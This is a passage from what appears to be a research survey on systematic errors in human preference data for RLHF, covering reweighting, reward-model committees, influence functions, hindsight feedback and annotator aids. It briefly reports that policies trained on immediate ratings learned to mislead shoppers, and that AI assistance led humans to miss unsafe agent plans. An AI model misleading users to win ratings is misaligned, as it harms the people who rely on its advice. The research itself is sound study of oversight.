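$$L(g) = -\,n_s \log \sigma(\beta_s\, g) \;-\; n_b \log \sigma(-\beta_b\, g)$$

The slope of this curve at g = 0 is ½(n_b β_b − n_s β_s). The curve has a single minimum, which lies at a positive g exactly when that slope is negative. The reward model therefore scores the sound answer higher if and only if

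$$n_s\,\beta_s \;>\; n_b\,\beta_b$$

When biased choices outnumber sound ones three to one, the sound choices outweigh them only if their β is more than three times as high. If β is the same for every choice, it cancels out of this condition and the majority always wins, which is why Horter and colleagues got equally poor results from fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. Assigning β at random didn't help either, because the values were unrelated to which choices were sound.

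The next table applies their formula, with θ = 0.40 and k = 30, to some possible estimates from the detector.

| D for the sound choice | D for the biased choice | Ratio of β_s to β_b | Answer favoured at 1 to 3 | At 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.8 | Biased | Biased |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 4.5 | Sound | Biased |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 20 | Sound | Sound |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Biased | Biased |

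Because k is so large, a modest difference between the two estimates is enough to overturn a large majority. For many comparisons, the method is closer to deleting the choices that the detector rejects than to gradually discounting them. In the last row, the detector has the two answers the wrong way round, so the reward model would favour the biased answer even if the annotators were evenly split.

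### Where the correct answers came from

When sound and biased choices are equally common, the choices contain no information about which answer is right. The condition then requires only that the detector give the sound choice the lower estimate. On CogBias validation data, the detector did so for 82.2% of pairs, and the trained model answered 82.7% of test questions correctly. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since a reward model also learns across questions, but the model could have learned which answers to prefer only from the detector.

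At three to one and five to one, the trained model did worse than the detector. A developer who discarded the choices and used the detector's verdicts as labels might well have done better, but Horter and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The results for individual biases show the same pattern. The detector was more than 85% accurate on 21 types of bias, and adjusting β raised the trained model's accuracy on each of them by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. On four types, the detector was less than 55% accurate and the gain was at most 1 point. Across all types, the rank correlation between the detector's accuracy and the gain was 0.84. A poor detector did not reduce the model's accuracy, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but accuracy with a fixed β was already about 2% and had little room to fall.

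They also added random errors to the detector's estimates and recalculated β. Even when the detector was right only 57% of the time, the average difference in β on pairs it judged correctly was 1.12 times the average difference on pairs it misjudged. They conclude that the method tolerates a noisy detector, but they didn't retrain any models in this test. The benefit from correct judgments was also only slightly larger than the damage from wrong ones, which doesn't show that β differs by the factor of three needed to outweigh a three-to-one majority.

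On CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the detector's verdicts tended to be backwards, and reversed its verdicts for those types. They also chose θ and k to separate sound from biased choices in labelled validation data. A developer with real comparisons would need similar examples, and would have to know which bias each comparison might involve before deciding whether to reverse a verdict.

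The method has an advantage where recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. The untrained Mistral model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time, while a version of the same model trained to follow instructions could, after the reversals, usually identify the biased answer when asked. Training on the adjusted comparisons turned some of that ability into better answers. But a good detector wasn't sufficient on BRU, where ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking detected biased answers with 98.0% accuracy and the trained model still got about half the questions wrong, perhaps because it had so few to learn from.

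### Weighting by difficulty

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment depends on how hard the comparison seems, which is estimated either from signals such as clicks and time spent or from a model's prediction.

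Horter and colleagues object that this treats everyone who answers a hard question alike, including those who get it right. This makes β_s and β_b equal in the condition above, so the weighting can't overturn a majority on any single pair.

Difficulty weighting can still help if the reward model applies what it learns from easy comparisons to hard ones. Suppose accurate answers win 80% of easy comparisons but only 40% of hard ones, where annotators can't check the facts, and there are four hard comparisons for every easy one. With β = 1 throughout, accurate answers win 48% of the time overall, and a reward model with a single weight for accuracy learns a slight penalty of 0.08. If β is 0.1 for the hard comparisons, it learns a bonus of 1.09 instead. This fits Singhal and colleagues' report that their reward models gave factuality more weight than existing methods did. The benefit depends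 on whether the reward model can recognise an accurate answer where annotators couldn't.

Horter and colleagues tested a version of their method on BRU that varied β only with the question. It scored 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β and 54.6% for a version that used only the chosen answer. This is a hard test of difficulty weighting because the simulated annotators were wrong three times out of four on every question, so the model had no easy questions to learn from.

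### Finding mistakes in the choices themselves

Other methods look for unreliable comparisons without an outside detector. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct while the policy trains, and gives less weight to pairs with doubtful labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from her disagreements with others. It assumes that every comparison has a true preference behind it. Xu, Ye and colleagues model each choice in two stages. The annotator first forms an intended choice, which outside factors may then flip, with a probability that varies by comparison.

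Methods that give less weight to unreliable comparisons can find careless annotators and stray clicks, because these disagree with the rest of the data. But when most annotators share a mistake, the correct choices are the ones that disagree, so these methods can discount them instead. In the first section's example, annotators who favour length choose the better answer, A, only 38% of the time. Halving the weight of every choice that contradicts the fitted reward would discount the votes for A and widen the fitted gap from −0.5 to −1.19, making the bias worse.

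An experiment with simulated robots and other control tasks suggests this danger is real. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made errors depend on features of the behaviour being compared instead of scattering them at random. In most settings, a method with no protection against errors did better than a leading method designed to resist them. A likely explanation is that a reward model can learn errors that follow a pattern, so they no longer look suspicious.

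### Asking a committee of reward models

A developer can check comparisons without relying on the same annotators by using reward models trained on other data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators' choices in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight scored the rejected response higher in 7% of comparisons, and five to seven did so in another 19%.

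Three people then judged 160 of the comparisons and explained their choices. When the whole committee and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original choice, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to a clear error by the original annotator. In one case, a user asked what to do on a date besides playing board games, and the annotator chose an answer that suggested board games.

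Disagreement among the three new judges was a much weaker sign of error. In those cases, the researchers traced only 2% of the unreliability to mislabelling and 94% to differences in taste, criteria or thresholds for a good answer. A method that treated every disputed choice as a mistake would therefore discard many real preferences.

Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that disagreed with all eight models. They also deleted the harmlessness comparisons whose labels agreed with only one to three models, since both answers in these were often bad, and kept the rest. With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts.

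A committee of models protects against the errors of individual models, but much less against errors they share. If eight models each misjudge 20% of pairs independently, all eight will be wrong on fewer than three pairs in a million, but if a single shared bias causes all their errors, they will all be wrong on the same 20% of pairs. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all penalised expressions of doubt, as annotators apparently do.

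When a committee of reward models shares the annotators' bias, it accepts their mistaken choices and may reject the choices of people who resisted the bias. The reward models that Liu and colleagues tested often disagreed with votes against the more stylish answer, so a committee of such models could reverse some of the most careful judgments in the data.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table compares three treatments based on the votes of six reward models. Scores are comparable only within a row.

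| Dataset | No cleaning | Delete labels that most models oppose | Reverse labels that most models oppose | Reverse labels that all models oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.37 |

Deleting the labels that contradicted most of the committee's models gave the highest score of any method on all four datasets. Reversing those labels raised the score on HH-RLHF but lowered it on the other three, drastically on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the committee had reliably identified mistakes, reversing them should have raised the score on all four.

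Yeh and Li examined 50 comparisons that the committee rejected in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them, and some had correct labels. Deleting these comparisons may therefore help by removing useless ones, whether or not the annotator made a mistake. They also note that without an answer key, they can't measure how many mistakes a method misses or how many sound choices it rejects. Their scores come from another reward model and from GPT-4o, either of which may share the committee's biases.

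### A test on real annotators' choices

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start from a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts. For every other comparison i, they estimate how giving it slightly more weight would change the reward model's loss on the trusted set:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

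The gradient ∇ℓ_i describes how the loss on comparison i changes with the model's parameters, and H measures the curvature of the training loss. A large positive score means training on comparison i moves the reward model away from the trusted judgments.

The researchers looked for length bias in HH-RLHF using a trusted set in which the chosen answers were helpful and short. People then judged the 100 highest-scoring comparisons and 100 picked at random.

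| Comparisons | Original choice wrong | Original choice right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 picked at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is better evidence than the simulations, because the mistakes were real and people identified them. The method found mistakes at more than three times the random rate, but reversing all 100 suspect choices would have corrected 47 labels and introduced 38 new errors. It would also have left most mistakes uncorrected. If 13% is a typical error rate, a training set of 15,000 comparisons, the size used in the other tests, contains nearly 2,000 mistakes.

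In those other tests, Min and colleagues planted biased labels themselves. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough for their method to catch more of these labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms. But the trusted set had to resemble the training data. When it came from a different dataset, the chance that a planted error scored higher than an ordinary comparison fell from 80% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

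The trusted set also determines what counts as a mistake. If short answers win in that set, the method will flag choices of longer answers as mistakes, including some by people who wanted the detail. The developer therefore still has to specify the bias to some extent, but can do so with examples instead of a formula.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Using a model to identify annotators' mistaken choices is circular, because a model that can do this could judge the outputs itself, and there is little reason to trust one that can't over an annotator. This is least troublesome for errors that have an independent definition, such as a fallacy of probability. It is a much bigger problem for tone or helpfulness, where the model's standard comes largely from human text and earlier human feedback.

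Models also have biases that people lack. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for sycophantic answers in language models but not in people, and a detector with that bias could treat a person's rejection of flattery as an error. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language model judges differed substantially from people and sometimes relied on superficial features, such as the year of a citation. Small models may be especially poor detectors. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured longer answers padded with copied text more strongly than the 70-billion-parameter version did.

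Agreement between several models is some evidence that a comparison is reliable. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had language models compare grammar corrections and checked 100 pairs with four human annotators. Where the annotators reached a consensus, unanimous model verdicts matched it 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for split verdicts. Developers can also use human judgments to guide the models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled comparisons using the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight examples from a reference set. The models can then apply a human standard to many comparisons, but they can also repeat any mistakes in the guidelines or examples.

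Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a model to infer what people really prefer, when they have said otherwise, risks paternalism. But they say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. They add that people's effort-saving shortcuts should be examined before they become part of a model that others will rely on.

The reply works well for the Linda problem, where people usually withdraw their answer once they see the mistake. It is weaker for some other patterns that Horter and colleagues call biases, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who still wants to avoid the loss after thinking it over has made no error by her own standard. The experiments also show only that people often err on a certain kind of question. The detector has to predict whether a particular annotator erred, and its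 predictions on CogBias were wrong about 18% of the time.

Keeping β fixed isn't neutral either, since it lets people who make a common mistake outvote those who avoid it. The more serious objection to discounting a choice is that the annotator never learns of it and so can't defend her choice. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck any label that the whole committee opposes, which would let them decide whether their own choices were mistakes.

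## Can people be helped to make fewer mistakes when they compare?

Developers can also prevent some mistakes by changing how they collect comparisons. Annotators have to guess less when they can see the results of following a piece of advice or the evidence for a claim. These changes usually cost more than reweighting choices already collected, and some cause new errors.

### Judging advice by its consequences

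People usually rate advice before they act on it, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, which the advice itself may have shaped. To avoid this, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what a user would do next and how it would turn out before asking for feedback.

Let z be what the user believes after reading an answer, s the facts, and U how well she ends up. The two kinds of feedback estimate different averages:

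$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here b(z) is the user's own view of the facts and W is the simulator's. Her beliefs affect both averages because they determine what she does. A misleading answer can also make the result look better than it is, but only in the first average.

In the shopping task, U is −1 if the shopper buys a product that lacks a feature she needs and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product has the feature, U is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the best purchase gives a U of 1. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and none on sale has it. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, so U is 0. A false answer leads her to buy a television, expecting U to be 1 when it is actually −1. With β = 1, she would choose the false answer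 73% of the time before learning that the television lacks 8K resolution, and 27% of the time afterwards.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on comparisons made straight after the conversation, and another on comparisons made after the shopper learned whether her purchase met her requirement. They then recruited 200 people, who each shopped with one of the two. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. The researchers counted returns as regret. Everyone also gave a second rating.

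| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Average U | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the first chatbot, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the shopper did. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is unusually direct evidence of error, because the same people changed their judgment after learning a fact that mattered to them.

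The study provides less evidence about training on human comparisons, because a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and made all the comparisons used for training. The study did not test whether annotators' comparisons in hindsight would produce an equally good chatbot. Shopping for a listed feature also has an unusually clear outcome, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events may need more elaborate simulation.

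The method also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the policy no incentive to mislead users, since those errors don't depend on what the policy told the user. That seems right, but the policy could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain diet works, annotators who see its predictions will favour advice to follow that diet, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this.

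### Help with finding flaws

When the flaw is already in the answer, an annotator needs help finding it more than she needs a forecast. In an early attempt to provide that help, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to critique code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

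Later experiments examined what kind of help works. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. A majority vote of unaided participants was right 80.6% of the time, while a fact-checking model with web search was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right more often than the model (71.3% compared with 60.5%).

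The researchers then showed ten versions of the model's output to different groups of people. People who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence trusted it too much, but people who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did not. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the model judged most sentences and unaided people judged the other 280. It rose to 91.3% when people saw the evidence, which implies that their accuracy on those 280 sentences rose to about 85%. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the more directive kinds of help made their judgements worse.

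*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar danger on a wider range of tasks. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For one kind of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered three possible answers, each with a short reason. For the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers. The table shows how often a vote among three people was right, without help and with it.

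| Help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with help, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They also recognised only 81.2% and 84.9% of the unsafe plans with the two kinds of help, compared with 89.7% without. This is a serious problem for preference data because unaided people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. When they all consult the same assistant, its mistakes push them in the same direction, so an aid meant to reduce error can replace random errors with systematic ones.

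To discourage blind trust, the researchers shuffled Sonnet's three answers and hid its confidence. But when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying models and 16% on a test about values. Perhaps its top answer was the most plausible of the three, even when wrong.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the changes. Each kind of help also came from a different model, and on some factual questions the assistants lacked the web search that the benchmark models had. Neither Shi and colleagues nor the DeepMind researchers asked people which of two outputs they preferred. Still, both experiments suggest giving annotators evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people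 relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. A developer who recorded annotators' decisions before and after the assistant's advice could see which choices it had changed.

### Telling annotators what to judge

Some apparent mistakes arise because annotators answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. Developers usually respond by looking for a formula that better describes how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to choose in the way a given formula assumes.

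Participants compared short paths that a vehicle took across a grid. Each move lost the vehicle at least a point, a coin earned it one and reaching the destination earned it 50. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination can earn more points than another path but involve worse decisions. The usual formula compares paths by points, while the regret model compares them by the quality of their decisions.

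The researchers tried to move people towards each formula in turn. The table shows whether people's choices fitted the target formula better than a control group's.

| Change | Target: points collected | Target: quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score on the target measure | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate the measure | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
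| Teach them, then switch to a different game | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

The first change is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the true scores would not need comparisons. The others are practical but were tested on groups of nine or ten people. In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" When the researchers added random tunnels to the grid, a question meant to move people towards a third formula significantly moved them towards the regret model instead, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

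Closer agreement with the formula didn't always help. People who had learned to count points did so more reliably, but the rewards that the researchers inferred from their choices led to worse behaviour than those inferred from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the points formula, which leaves some features of the reward undetermined.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't test this for values people already hold, because the participants learned the value of every coin and road from the researchers. Real annotators have views of their own, and instructions could change those views too.

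Whether instructions reveal an annotator's preferences or reshape them seems to depend on what the developer has decided in advance. If the developer asks about the quality of decisions, the annotator knows what to consider, but her answer can still surprise the developer. If the developer tells her to ignore length, the developer has already decided whether length matters, and her choices mainly show how well she follows the instruction. Such an instruction may be useful, since annotators disagree less when they follow a shared standard, but that standard is the developer's.

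D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers already tell annotators beforehand how to interpret good behaviour, and then filter out or merge their disagreements. They conclude that RLHF resembles content moderation as well as survey research. Annotators may also adjust their choices without instruction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

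### Recording how people decide

Developers can also record more about each comparison without changing the task. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing analysed, response times provided information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Annotation platforms typically record these times already.

Response times need careful calibration because people differ so much in sensitivity. When one bar was a single step closer to the target, the least sensitive participant would have chosen it about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Xing's formula represents this difference with different values of β, which may reflect eyesight and effort as much as attention. A slow, uncertain choice may therefore mean different things for different people.

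Where people look could reveal a different kind of error, which Xing treats as a default. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with nearly as large a rise in the odds of choosing it as a full step of real difference. The looking may have caused the choice or followed it. If it caused the choice, a bright heading could win votes just by attracting attention.

Comparing bars is a perceptual task with a known right answer, whereas comparing two essays takes minutes and involves taste. A long response time on essays might reflect a difficult choice, a slow reader or an interruption. Records of reading could still be useful in simple cases, such as when an annotator never scrolled to the second half of an answer.

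### Lessons from survey design

Survey researchers have long dealt with answers that depend on how they ask the question. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey research in several respects, including how developers define the population that annotators represent and whether the questions measure what they are supposed to.

Randomising the order of the outputs is one of the simplest remedies. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but annotators favour whichever output they see first by 1.0.

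| Order | A wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| B always first | 38% | −0.5 |
| Random order, not recorded | 60% | 0.4 |
| Random order, recorded and included in the fit | 82% when first, 38% when second | 0.5 |

Randomising the order in which outputs appear turns the order bias into noise, which shrinks A's measured lead but does not eliminate it. Recording the order too makes it possible to recover the full gap, because chance decides which output comes first, regardless of quality. Length is harder to deal with because it is part of the answer rather than assigned by chance.

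Repeating a comparison on another day measures how stable a person's choices are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this for finding people who answer without having a preference, and varying the wording for finding preferences that people construct on the spot. Repetition won't expose a steady bias, since someone who always favours long answers will choose the long one both times. It also gives weak evidence about close comparisons. An annotator who picks A 62% of the time gives the same answer twice only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin.

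Surveys often let people say they don't know, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that this option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. An annotator who can abstain doesn't have to guess about a program she can't follow. But abstention helps only if she realises she can't judge, and a fluent false answer may leave her confident that she can. If cautious annotators abstain and overconfident ones don't, the remaining choices could be more biased than before.

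Working conditions are the hardest source of error to study because developers seldom release records of them. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public preference data often include timestamps and sometimes identify annotators, but usually omit workload, breaks and what people had read earlier in the day. They model the recorded win rate as an average over annotators' states:

$$\bar p(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{state}}\big[\,\sigma\big(r(A \mid \text{state}) - r(B \mid \text{state})\big)\,\big]$$

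Suppose rested annotators choose A over B 62% of the time, exhausted annotators choose it 38% of the time, and exhausted annotators make 80% of the comparisons. A then wins about 43% of the time overall, and hiring more people on the same shifts won't change that.

These numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and give the effect size that an initial audit should look for, but some of the tests require data that only developers have. A developer could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning people to compare outputs at the start or the end of a shift.

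### What better comparisons are worth

Reweighting can change how much an old choice counts, but it can't show what an annotator would have chosen if she had known a fact she missed. Outcomes and evidence can supply the missing fact, and response times can help show where one may be missing. Randomising the order separates the effect of position from that of quality. Training and new wording can make it clearer what a choice means, but they add no facts about the outputs.

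Helping annotators compare more accurately can cost less than paying for more comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two outputs is better is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the annotator's attention. For the program with a hidden security hole, Xing's bound was 325 comparisons. If seeing test results raised the annotator's attention from 0.05 to 0.5, the bound would fall to 4.

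The extra cost per comparison is often much smaller than that. In the experiments with paths on a grid, participants who first learned a formula took about twice as long as those who didn't, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. If doubling the time also doubled attention, a developer would need a quarter as many comparisons and spend half as much in total. Discarded data and testing add costs beyond this pay. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 19 of the 49 people in their training experiment and 33 of the 60 in their wording experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. A simulator or an assistant also needs testing, since its errors will affect everyone who uses it.

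A developer doesn't have to pay for better conditions on every comparison. Suppose annotators compared 500 pairs of long and short answers with evidence in front of them, and the pairs were drawn at random from a much larger set of ordinary comparisons. If long and short answers won about equally often, the standard error of the average gap between them would be about 0.09. That is small enough to detect a length bias of 0.4, which the ordinary comparisons could never reveal by themselves, provided the evidence corrects the bias without adding another.

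## Is there a settled preference behind inconsistent choices?

Every correction described so far assumes that the annotator has a settled preference, which her choices reflect imperfectly. If she has no such preference, there is nothing for the correction to recover. Someone who picks output A on Monday and output B on Tuesday, when nothing relevant has changed, may have made a mistake on one of those days, or she may have had no settled preference on either day.

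### Preferences formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues base their doubts about preference data on sixty years of research in psychology and survey methods. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their answers from months earlier. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They don't predict what people do or fit their answers to related questions.

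Preference reversals are harder to spot. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each option on a scale. Both answers may be repeatable, so asking the same question again wouldn't expose the conflict. A developer's conclusion about which option was better would depend on whether they collected comparisons or scores.

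Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options in mind, and instead construct a preference when asked for one, using whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, people choose differently when a treatment's 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. A constructed preference still shows which considerations the person responds to, but it may not hold in another setting.

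Comparing two model outputs is often easier than answering an abstract political question, especially when one output is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues expect more trouble when annotators judge political neutrality, harm, emotional support or controversial advice.

### How stable are annotators' ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two datasets that used 100-point scales. Annotators scored models' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers paired very similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

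Neither figure measures only instability. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same answer to the same prompt, and in the others a difference between the answers might have justified the different scores. A wider search of PRISM, covering 43,933 pairs, gave a rate of 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to seem more harmful. For example, one prompt was about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details it keeps on its pupils.

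The other three PluriHarms pairs are more informative, because the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm score, by wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

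Many people's scores for the app changed a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as noise would. The average score for the reactor fell by 15 points with the second wording, and one annotator's score fell from 100 to 0. Adding annotators would average out the changes for the app but not the drop for the reactor. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests.

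Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored an identical answer from the same model more than once. They read each case and judged what had probably caused the scores to differ.

| Judged cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
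| Fault in the measurement | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's political statement got 63 and 85 |

These cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The causes are also the researchers' interpretations. For example, they put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the first row because they could think of no preference anyone might have about such content.

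An annotator's comparisons can be stable even when her ratings aren't. The annotator who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might still choose it over a rude reply every time. But if she had to choose between two polite greetings, her choice would look like any other comparison, whether or not she preferred either one.

Repeating comparisons is a weaker check than repeating ratings because each answer carries less information. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. But with 20 repeated comparisons, a developer could hardly tell someone who chooses A 75% of the time from someone choosing at random. Their expected rates of self-agreement differ by 12.5 percentage points, and the standard error is about 11 points.

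### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

Unstable judgments matter more if they change the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and simulated five-person panels voting on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter.

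This doesn't show that the stricter labels are better. The measure of inconsistency compared how much a person's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, rather than comparing repeated answers. Someone who saw large differences between mild and serious privacy requests would therefore count as inconsistent. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half also changed some verdicts, so part of the effect may come from using fewer people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

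Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency isn't just inattention, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and because it varies with wording and content. The effect of wording on the reactor scores seems hard to explain by carelessness alone. Their argument is weaker for greetings, because people probably pay the least attention to items that seem pointless to score.

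Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for these patterns, for instance by giving each annotator and each item its own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, and that choosing A in 75% of contexts can amount to a weak preference worth training on. But they argue that a single noise distribution does not distinguish answers that contain no information about values from answers whose information depends on the wording.

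Suppose two annotators each choose A over B 75% of the time. The first does so under every wording of the question, while the second always chooses A under three wordings and always chooses B under a fourth. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each annotator's choices, pooled across wordings, gives both a reward gap of 1.1. If the developer later uses only the fourth wording, the second annotator will always choose B. A model with a term for wording could predict this, but the developer would still have to decide under which wording, if any, the annotator's choices revealed what she wanted.

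### Purifying preferences

Economists faced this question when experiments showed that seemingly irrelevant details change what people choose. Many adopted what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen if her reasoning had been sound, and use that to judge what would make her better off. A developer who tries to recover an annotator's intended preference does something similar, though usually for one error at a time.

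Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification relies on an implausible picture of the mind. It treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences before they become choices. But nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

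In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would accept to sell it back. They asked other students to choose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. It is hard to see why already having the mug should more than double its value, so the difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

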